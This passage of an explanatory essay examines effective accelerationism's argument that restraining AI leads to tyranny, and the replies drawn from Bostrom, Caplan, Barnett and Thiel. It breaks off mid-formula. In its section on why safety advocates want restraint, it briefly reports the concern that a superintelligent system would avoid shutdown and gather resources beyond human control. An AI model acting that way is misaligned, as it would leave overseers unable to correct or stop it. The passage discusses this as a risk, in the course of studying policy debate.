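# Is tyranny the alternative to rapid AI development? Effective accelerationism's argument and the replies of safety advocates

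## What effective accelerationism says about AI and tyranny

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose adherents want artificial intelligence and other technology to advance as fast as possible, guided by markets rather than governments. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter, now X. Its adherents argue that every realistic way to halt or slow AI leads to lasting tyranny or something equally bad. This "tyranny argument" has spread well beyond the movement. If the argument is right, even someone who fears AI should want it soon.

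Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want companies and governments to restrain, test or govern it, though they disagree about how much. They usually reply to effective accelerationists that delay keeps choices open, that states can enforce restraint with limited powers, and that unchecked development can also lead to tyranny.

Tyranny here means rule by a person, party, company or state that the people under it cannot check or remove. Its permanence matters as much as its cruelty. Both accelerationists and safety advocates worry about lock-in, meaning conditions that later generations cannot undo. AI increases this worry because a ruler with capable machines needs fewer willing soldiers, officials and informers.

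### The movement and its texts

An account called "Beff Jezos", a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, launched e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the May 2022 announcement and reports that its author later admitted it was partly a joke. The movement's name was a jab at effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good they can and have long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity. Longer texts followed on the newsletter platform Substack, and Studio Dirt dates the canonical ones from July 2022 onwards.

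Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue mostly by analogy with physics. They describe life as matter that has become good at capturing energy, and a market economy as a kind of intelligence that does the same for a civilisation. They argue that anyone who tries to steer such a system from above will fail because it is too chaotic to model. They thought this would hold even for a government that could see everything through what they called a "CCP-style panopticon" (after the Chinese Communist Party). Their main objection to central control in 2022 was that it does not work, rather than that it is oppressive, though they remarked in passing that a hierarchy fails once somebody corrupts the top of it.

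In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware. Later that month he explained his politics at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

By then the movement had a richer and better-known ally. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023 and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. In the manifesto, some 5,200 words of short declarations, many beginning "We believe", Andreessen argues that technology is the only dependable source of growth and that free markets are the best way to discover what to build. He closes with a list of "patron saints" that includes Verdon's pseudonymous account,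 as 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* notes. (A "decel", in the movement's slang, is someone who wants to slow technology down.) Meyer (2023) titled his article *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The firm still stands by the text, and in January 2026 it reposted the episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

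Verdon explained his views again in mid-2026 to the physicist Steve Hsu, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, recorded in Berkeley for a documentary film. The slogan was still "accelerate or die", but the interview covered tyranny at far greater length than the newsletters had. Verdon designs AI hardware and Andreessen invests in AI companies, so both have a financial stake in the outcome, which is a reason to check their factual claims but doesn't refute them.

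### Why safety advocates want restraint

Engineers train an advanced AI system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system does well on examples, but they cannot tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what its makers or users intend. Current methods are imperfect, but people can usually catch a failure and fix it.

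Safety advocates doubt that this will stay true of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Avoiding shutdown and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so such a system would have reason to do both, and people might then be unable to stop it. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour AIs over humans, a claim Fridman put to Verdon. Safety advocates also worry about misuse. A terrorist could get expert help with a pathogen, or a government could use AI to inform on people around the clock.

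These fears reached people outside specialist forums in 2023. The New Atlantis describes the two documents that did most to spread them. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed.

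The letter called for a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable AI. A pause can be temporary or indefinite, and it can apply to one company, one country or everybody. Because chips are easier to count than ideas, proposals for a pause often regulate compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI.

The founders of e/acc did not dismiss all of this. Bayeslord called alignment "reliability engineering" and considered it valuable work, but also wanted "the power hungry to lose". Much of the dispute is therefore about who gets to control AI in the name of safety.

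### The argument in steps

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he considered the concentration of AI's power in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks, especially if it were held by a mixture of the government and the companies that control the flow of information. He said such an oligopoly could even persuade the public that AI had never existed, and he called such authoritarian control "the darkest timeline".

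Later in the conversation he tied the danger to safety policy. He said safety is "the perfect cover" for centralising power because no amount of control is ever enough. An authority that has made the world 99.99 per cent safe, he argued, can always ask for more surveillance to add another nine. He said he was predicting corruption, not alleging that it had already happened. He wanted "separation of AI and state" and wide access to the tools. The temptation he described is real, but giving in to it is not inevitable. Aviation regulators have worked for decades to make flying safer without seeking to monitor people at home.

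On Manifold in 2026, Hsu turned the worry into what he called a syllogism. He argued that anyone who wants to keep dangerous AI from existing has to stop everyone from building it, because if Singapore continues, Singapore wins. Stopping everyone requires a world government, which will control the laboratories and dictate what they build, and the people who run it will be able to control the rest of humanity. Verdon agreed, and said he expects abuse because concentrated power attracts people who want power, so the founders' good intentions are no protection. He granted that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a good person, but he worried about who might take the company away from him.

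With the unspoken steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. A restraint that prevents dangerous AI has to bind everyone who could build it.
2. Binding everyone requires a few people to hold sweeping power over laboratories, chips and researchers.
3. Those people will abuse the power or lose it to others who will, and with AI at their command nobody will be able to remove them.
4. Weaker restraints offer no escape, because they end in something equally bad.
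5. All these outcomes are worse than what fast development is likely to bring.
6. Therefore people should develop AI fast.

Hsu's syllogism ends with the abuse of power. The argument depends just as much on the claims about weaker restraints and about the results of going fast, which accelerationists discuss much less.

### Four versions

Accelerationists mean at least four different things when they warn about the alternative to speed, and they often run them together.

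One argument is that enforcing a halt to AI would take a police state. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) summarizes Andreessen's June 2023 essay as arguing that AI is mathematics and code, which nobody can contain the way they contain plutonium, so only totalitarian oppression could stop it. Verdon told Hsu that the enforcers would have to police "every ounce of compute" and every tinkerer in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge. This reminded Hsu of the science fiction saga *Dune*, in which a holy war ends with thinking machines banned on pain of death.

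For this argument to hold, accelerationists have to show that people could build dangerous AI at home, so that monitoring a limited number of large data centres would not be enough. They also have to show that enforcement powers would spread from chips to everything else. Verdon himself has provided some of the best evidence against the first point. He complained to Fridman that AI hardware depends on one dominant chip designer (Nvidia), one main manufacturer (TSMC, in Taiwan) and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML), and that whoever captures any link in that chain captures the field. If he is right, governments could restrain the largest projects without entering anybody's house. His argument gets stronger over time, however. As engineers learn to get more out of fewer chips, a ban has to cover smaller and smaller computers, so a permanent halt would require much more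 far-reaching enforcement than a short one.

In the cartel version of the argument, regulation leads to tyranny by leaving AI in the hands of a few large companies and the state, with no need for secret police. Verdon warned Fridman of a "government backed AI cartel" with absolute power over the people. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes Andreessen on the same danger, which he calls regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Proponents of this version must show that regulation would drive out smaller developers, that the remaining companies and the government would collude instead of checking each other, and that the market would otherwise have stayed open.

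Verdon conceded that AI was already centralising because developers concentrate compute and data, though he expected a correction. If AI centralises even without regulation, regulation is one cause among several, and some kinds of regulation might slow the process. His remedy is open-source AI, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open models keep the leader's competitors close behind.

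Effective accelerationists also fear that an authoritarian rival will win the AI race. Andreessen concludes in his June essay that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and exports its use of AI for controlling populations. A month later, Fortune (2023) reported, he said that many people who run countries would find the Chinese model "quite compelling", and that policy conversations in Washington change completely once somebody mentions China. The second remark is as much about persuasion as about danger. His colleague Anjney Midha told Semafor (2025) that the United States has no choice: "We must win."

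In a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, blames secrecy for the spread of Beijing's values through Chinese AI models. He argues that Chinese developers gave their models away while American laboratories kept theirs closed. His account doesn't involve a pause in development, so it can't count as evidence against pausing.

Anyone who argues from the threat of a rival has to show that the rival would continue while others stopped, that its lead would become lasting domination, and that no agreement could restrain it. Verdon offers little support for the last claim. When an interviewer raised a pause by both the United States and China, he answered that "secretly they wouldn't pause" because the upside is too great. This gives a motive for cheating, but he did not discuss whether inspectors would detect it.

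The remaining version of the argument is that a pause never ends and society stagnates. Verdon described two paths to Fridman, one of growth and one on which people let go of technology and "move back in the forest". In 2026 he imagined two Earths threatened by an asteroid. People on the Earth that accelerates live long lives, have a settlement on Mars and can deflect the asteroid, while the Earth ruled by a regime like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is hit by it. Andreessen's insistence on growth in his manifesto also belongs to this version.

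To show that a pause would cause stagnation, accelerationists would have to show that it could never be lifted, and that existing AI and the rest of science could not keep living standards rising. The risk of an asteroid strike adds little to their case, because asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity arrive tens of millions of years apart. That is an argument against a pause that lasts for ages, but not against one of ten years. Stagnation is also not strictly tyranny, since voters could freely choose it and keep choosing it, and it becomes comparable to tyranny only if people can no longer reverse it.

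### How the versions fit together

None of these claims follows from another. Licensing could produce a cartel in a country with no more surveillance than it has today. A rival could pull ahead even if nobody policed AI development, and a cautious culture could stagnate and still hold free elections. The police state and the victorious rival cannot even result from the same policy at the same time, because a world authority that enforced a halt everywhere would stop the rival too.

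Accelerationists do have a serious argument, which is that limiting AI development poses a dilemma. They say that enforcing limits on everyone would require a police state, while exempting anyone would let them control the future. The argument's force depends on whether there is an option in between, such as an agreement among the few states that control the supply of advanced chips.

The versions of the argument also conflict. People who fear China often want the government and the laboratories to work together in secret, which would create the cartel that another version warns against. Verdon raised this objection himself with Fridman and rejected it, arguing that competition is America's main advantage over its rivals. He has more difficulty reconciling the argument with his claim, made to Hsu in 2026, that people do not have the power to stop progress. If that is true, a ban might still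 do a great deal of harm, but it would not freeze civilisation permanently.

### What the conclusion requires

Even if some restraints lead to tyranny, tyranny is *the* alternative to rapid development only if every restraint leads to it, and Verdon's interviews show how hard that claim is to defend. Fridman read him a list of proposed safety measures: independent audits, a fixed share of spending on safety, precautions once a company finds dangerous capabilities in its models, and legal liability for foreseeable harm. The list included neither a halt to development nor a police state. Verdon replied that the proposed share, 30 per cent, was arbitrary and that auditors would appear without a law because customers would want them. He then turned to what he really opposed, which was large companies and government getting too close. That is reasonable to oppose, but he did not explain how liability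 for foreseeable harm would bring it about. When Fridman asked about a middle ground between a cutoff and full speed, Verdon said the market would provide the caution.

He has since softened his position, saying on Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks a balance is important. He could imagine some regulation of AI, if it were as limited as a central bank's single decision on interest rates, although he thinks none is best for now. Since he can imagine acceptable regulation, he no longer believes that every restraint ends in tyranny. He believes that the present proposals are bad, so he has to argue against each of them separately.

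Critics have attacked the same weak point. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, a Techdirt essay reposted by Pam (2025), criticises the "binary choice" between accelerating and dying, and calls the movement authoritarian for presenting its technological programme as inevitable. The charge of authoritarianism has some merit, because people who cannot stop a process have no say in it either, but it fits poorly with Verdon's pleas to put AI in everyone's hands.

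Accelerationists also need to compare the risk of tyranny with the dangers of going fast. Verdon told Fridman that abuse of centralised power has a "much higher likelihood" than AI doom, because history is full of such abuse while the doom scenarios come from films. Minutes earlier he had refused to estimate the probability of doom, saying the future is too chaotic for anyone to calculate. But if nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody can rank it below the chance of tyranny. Tyrannies have happened and AI takeovers have not, which gives his ranking some support, but we can learn little from history about machines that have never existed before.

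A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Let *t* be the chance of lasting tyranny and *x* the chance of some other AI catastrophe, and suppose for simplicity that the two are equally bad and cannot both happen. Going fast is then the safer course only if

*t*(fast) + *x*(fast) < *t*(restraint) + *x*(restraint).

In a hypothetical example, a restraint raises the chance of tyranny from 5 to 10 per cent but cuts the chance of another catastrophe from 10 to 3 per cent. The total risk falls from 15 to 13 per cent, so restraint would be the safer choice even though the accelerationist was right that it makes tyranny more likely.

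The warning about the darkest timeline is mostly about one of the four quantities, tyranny under restraint, but *t*(fast) is not zero. When Fridman asked what would happen if one company leapt ahead and kept its secrets, Verdon answered that he doubts AI progress will be that sudden. Much of the argument depends on that forecast. A full comparison also includes the benefits of speed, which Verdon calls unimaginable, and option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Option value favours whichever path is easier to reverse. Safety advocates say restraint is easier to reverse, because a government can lift a ban but nobody can undo an extinction. Accelerationists answer that the people in charge of the ban will never lift it.

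### Who else shares the worry

Many people outside e/acc accept parts of the argument, including some who fear AI. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. According to Verdon, Musk also feared that OpenAI would gain a monopoly over the models that shape what people believe, and built a competitor for that reason. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a programme called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first. Verdon placed it between his own movement and the safety camp. The researcher Matthew Barnett, without relying on e/acc's claims about physics, has argued that an indefinite ban would need a global police state.

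Hsu, who sides with Verdon, thinks most of the people he calls doomers are altruists with no wish to seize power, though he expects some of them to seize it anyway. Safety advocates who fear that AI will help a small group capture a state have much the same fear as Verdon, even if their remedy is closer oversight of AI companies.

Verdon also told Fridman, without naming anyone, that proponents of AI safety had proposed a "global panopticon", with centralised perception of everything that goes on. The most likely source is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. How fair the accusation is depends largely on whether Bostrom was recommending such a system or asking when anyone would need it.

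## Bostrom's thought experiment about worldwide surveillance

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, like nuclear fission, which gave people both power stations and bombs. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wisdom.

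Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students would have tried to guess why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, though probably only after a few cities had been destroyed, and it would have needed informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions to enforce the ban. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more.

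The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

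- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group in advance, even from acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. Nobody can reliably get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many want money or power, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

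Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Dangers and remedies

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation, and they call for different responses.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Extremely effective policing in every country |
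| Powerful states gain by using a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| Very many people each do a little damage for private gain | Much worse global warming | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| Careful people go ahead and are unlucky | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, which Bostrom considers a weak defence |

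Bostrom considers four general remedies: restricting technology, changing what people want, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing states far more effectively. Like the accelerationists, he rejects a general halt to technology, which he says would mean permanent stagnation and would itself be an existential catastrophe. However, he favours holding back some especially dangerous lines of research.

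He also expects little from changing people's motives. Nobody knows how many people intent on destruction it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. The number might be one, a thousand or a million, and Bostrom treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people is a change of only about 0.3 of a factor of ten. That lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points if the plausible range covers six factors of ten, or by about 10 points if it covers three.

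That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks the two together would protect against most black balls, and that some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, every country would have to police its own population, including countries whose constitutions protect privacy.

### The freedom tag

To illustrate such policing, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, which AI interprets in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their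 own, including most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers. In a note, Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

Bostrom does not estimate what this would have cost in 2019, but he calculates that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people then alive, that comes to nearly $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1 per cent only if GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. Cheap monitoring would remove an old obstacle to tyranny. The East German secret police employed around 90,000 people to watch a country of some 16 million, and still could not listen to everyone.

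### What Bostrom endorses

Verdon's complaint that safety advocates "proposed" a global panopticon is wrong about this paper, though it has some basis. Bostrom claims that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he says other reasons may outweigh it and offers no judgement on the overall balance. In practice, he suggests starting with narrow measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely supervised providers.

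Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom leans further towards building the system. He argues that a danger might give only days or hours of warning, while a surveillance network takes years to set up, so a state might build the capacity in advance and hold it in reserve. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledges that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it, but says the risk might be worth accepting. He also remarks that a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone would in theory be satisfactory for preventing catastrophe.

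Bostrom describes several ways that worldwide surveillance could lead to tyranny. Despots could use better social control to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anybody try an alternative. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system, but he leaves open how well this would work. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse system from being built in a panic. That may be true, but any government could use the same argument to justify any amount of surveillance.

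Critics tend to quote one sentence from the summary at the front of the paper, where Bostrom writes that a general defence against inventions that give everyone the means of mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* quotes it as an example of the case for government oversight of risky research. In the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, the essayist cites it as a position that Bostrom "explicitly advocates". But the sentence is conditional, and Bostrom can state what such a defence would require without recommending it. Still, he put the sentence under the heading "Policy Implications", so it is easy to see why readers took it as advice.

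### Thiel's one-world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, has attached more importance to the paper than anyone else. In *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, Bullard reconstructs a 2023 lecture in Paris in which Thiel suggested that the Antichrist might appear as someone like Bostrom. In some Christian traditions the Antichrist unites humanity under one rule before the end of the world, and Thiel applies the name to almost any attempt at such unity. Bullard criticizes Thiel, but she too writes that Bostrom was "proposing" a system of global governance and predictive policing.

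Thiel explained his reasoning at length in October 2024 in *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview with Peter Robinson. He begins with two old stories about the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, neither of which gives a convincing reason why people would hand the whole world to one ruler. Thiel thinks people have had such a reason since 1945, because they fear weapons that could destroy everything. A would-be ruler could talk constantly about Armageddon and offer "peace and safety" in return for power. Thiel then applies Bostrom's two remedies, world government and extremely effective policing, to AI. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous system, he says, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

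Thiel does not deny that the technology is dangerous. He says people should worry about both Armageddon and a world state, but much more about the world state, because nobody is worried about it. That a danger is neglected may be a reason to put more effort into it, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. Thiel also thinks stopping technological development is more dangerous than continuing it, since people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and drift towards totalitarian rule. *EA as Antichrist* lays out his argument as a list of premises, one of which is that AI appears to be the only source of technological growth in the near term. Without that premise, restricting AI would not mean stagnation.

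Thiel also says in the interview that Bostrom's solution involves forcing people not to hold too diverse a set of views, which Bostrom does not recommend. Bostrom lists diverse motives among the features of the default condition, but he thinks changing people's motives is mostly impractical. The policing he discusses is for acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

Thiel has since extended the accusation from Bostrom to the safety movement as a whole. He discussed his ideas about doomsday with a series of interviewers, including the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that in leaked recordings of lectures from that year, he described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. *Peter Thiel just gave the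 public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay that Thiel and Sam Wolfe published in the religious journal *First Things* in July 2026. Thiel portrays AI safety researchers as unwitting "legionnaires" who help build what a future tyrant would need, including worldwide treaties and coordinated moratoriums on AI.

This claim is broader than the one about keystrokes. Thiel now has to show only that a tyrant could take over the institutions that the founders of an AI treaty set up, not that the treaty requires a police state. But a tyrant could use almost any powerful institution, and a company like Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to governments, would be among the most useful. Lichtenberg objects that the theory ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with someone who sees its supporters as servants of the Antichrist.

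Thiel also said at the Aspen Ideas Festival in July 2026 that Pope Leo XIV's calls to regulate AI would slow the United States and give China an advantage, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. That warning conflicts with the warning about a world state, and the same conflict arises when accelerationists combine the two.

### Why a world government might last

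Thiel is wrong that nobody worries about a world state. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, examined the danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan asked whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended quickly because such regimes are bound to fail or because the world was lucky.

In a passage he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan identifies succession as the key to a totalitarian regime's survival. The founders usually believe in the system, but their successors may not. Khrushchev denounced Stalin within three years of Stalin's death, and Mao's successors opened China to markets. A regime could try to raise heirs who know nothing of the outside world, but a closed country falls behind its rivals. If it opens up enough to compete, its future leaders see how people live elsewhere. A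 world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals and its heirs would have no freer country to compare it with. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

Ordinary people would also have nowhere to go. A central objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Thiel made the same point to Robinson when he compared a one-world state to East Germany with no escape.

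On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about half a per cent per century. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork, but he thought that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily lead to this outcome, which he considered worse. His figure covers every route to a world state, so it doesn't show how much a particular restraint on AI would add to the risk. *Stable totalitarianism* describes several unlikely steps, in which a regime first has to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. An international body that inspects data centres might make the first step a little easier, but without an army or the power to tax, it would still be far from able to rule.

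Caplan's argument also poses a problem for accelerationists. He wrote that the great technological danger is anything that helps a regime solve the problem of succession. An AI that monitored officials for disloyalty and kept carrying out a dead founder's orders could help with succession more than any tool Stalin had, and faster development would make such an AI available sooner.

### Whether AI fits the thought experiment

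The freedom tag is meant for a world in which individuals can cause a catastrophe with materials they can find anywhere. Today's most capable AI systems pose a different problem because developers need large data centres to train them. Suppose a system takes 10^26 operations to train. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years, so a developer who wants to finish in three months needs nearly 13,000 chips running continuously. A government can look for that many chips through sales records and electricity use, without monitoring what people type.

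Bostrom does not class advanced AI with the easy nukes. In a note, he gives a race to build superintelligence as a real-world case of powerful actors facing bad incentives, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. He doubts that domestic surveillance would do much about such conflicts between powerful actors, and thinks it could make them worse. His remedy is global governance, which he says need not extend to unrelated matters. Thiel and Caplan can still object that any global authority might grow into a world government, but that objection concerns the authority's powers, and the freedom label does not strengthen it.

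AI would come closer to Bostrom's scenario if falling costs eventually let a small group train a dangerous system on ordinary computers. He thinks a weapon that could kill billions in a single use would be dangerous enough to fit the scenario even if a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make it. An uncontrollable superintelligence would meet that standard. Easy nukes would be dangerous because some people can't be deterred from using them, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that this is true of more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Superintelligence would be worse in one respect, because an ambitious programmer who wrongly believed it safe could cause the same disaster without wanting to.

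Dangerous abilities could also spread while training remained expensive. Anyone who has a finished model's parameters can run it on far less hardware than its developers used to train it, so a thief or a careless company could make it available to many people. Governments might still have other ways to prevent harm. People who used a model to design a pathogen would need DNA, for example, and governments could supervise the firms that supply it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues more generally that surveillance is only one of a range of antidotes to dangerous technologies. Bostrom accepts that targeted measures help, but warns that they cover only some of the possible black balls and may work only for a time.

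Accelerationists are therefore right about one case. If anybody could build a catastrophic AI at home and nobody had found a defence, governments could enforce a ban only with something close to Bostrom's panopticon. But faster development would not prevent that situation and could bring it about sooner. It might also lead to the same surveillance. Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Thiel expects the tyrant to arrive before the catastrophe, as in the biblical accounts, but a catastrophe could also persuade people to accept a tyrant.

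## A ban on advanced AI with no end date

As long as training a powerful AI takes thousands of chips, governments could enforce a ban on it without searching people's homes. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that training won't always take so many chips, and that a long ban would therefore end in a police state. He wrote the essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many readers wanted a pause.

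Barnett defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market and have no fixed expiry date, though they need not be permanent. He defines advanced AI as a system that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He put the chance of society imposing such restrictions at 10 to 50 per cent. Yudkowsky had already demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, and Barnett thought that a pause intended to be short might also last longer than planned. He took no firm view on short pauses and was sympathetic to licences and compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, so he opposes far less than Verdon does.

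### From tax havens to a police state

Barnett argues that if AI can replace human labour, a country that builds it while everyone else abstains could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares this incentive with that of tax havens. Governments have a strong interest in agreeing on a high minimum tax on capital, and they have tried several times, but some countries still undercut the others because they profit from it. The gain from building AI would be much larger. He concludes that a lasting ban would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with countries that refuse to join.

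The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is. A tax haven needs only a lenient law and some banks, while a country that wants to train a frontier model today needs thousands of chips that very few companies can make. Barnett replies that this need is temporary. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computation, he argues that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. He adds that once somebody has trained such an AI, anyone can copy it, and that it might run on a home computer, since the brain uses only 12 watts.

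The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Barnett calculates that even if an international ban made hardware 1,000 per cent more expensive, a decade of ordinary progress might bring the price back to where it was. Algorithms improve even faster. He cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved roughly every nine months. He believes this progress comes mostly from small experiments and ideas researchers share online. To halt it, governments would need a worldwide monitoring apparatus and a police force that suppresses "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He illustrates this by quoting Bostrom's description of the freedom tag. He adds that the damage could outlast the ban because distrust and corruption persist, as East Germany's political culture has since reunification.

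Barnett hedges this conclusion more than people who cite it usually do. He writes that a global police state is "plausibly" the only way to sustain a ban for more than a few decades, and that this is uncertain because nobody knows how well humanity can coordinate. He argues that the ban would eventually fail without a police state, but says explicitly that he is not accusing pause advocates of wanting one.

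He even accepts that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he didn't think the evidence for that was good enough, partly because GPT-4 seemed to handle the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Someone much more worried about AI could therefore agree with everything he says about enforcement and still want the ban.

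### How quickly training gets cheaper

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the rates of progress. Suppose a dangerous AI costs $100 million to train today, and that governments could no longer enforce a ban without intrusive policing once the cost had fallen to $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which is about 13.3 halvings. If the price of computing halves every *c* years and the compute needed halves every *a* years, this takes

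13.3 / (1/*c* + 1/*a*) years.

| Assumption | Price of computing halves every | Compute needed falls | Years until training costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates like those Barnett cites | 2.5 years | by half every 9 months | about 8 |
| Faster progress in algorithms | 2.5 years | sixfold every year | about 4.5 |
| Chips stop improving | never | by half every 9 months | about 10 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 2.5 years | not at all | about 33 |
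| A ban slows both | 5 years | by half every 4 years | about 30 |

At Barnett's 2023 price, $100 million buys about 10^26 operations, as in the earlier example with nearly 13,000 chips. In the first row, after eight years of better algorithms, a developer could do the same job in the same three months with about 11 of those chips, which would fit in one or two servers. The $10,000 threshold is arbitrary, but raising or lowering it tenfold changes the answer by only about two years at those rates.

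Freezing chip technology completely would add only about two years to the figure in the first row, while freezing algorithms would add 25. A government that controlled every chip factory in the world but did not restrict researchers would therefore gain very little time.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability, *C*, and assumed that

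*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

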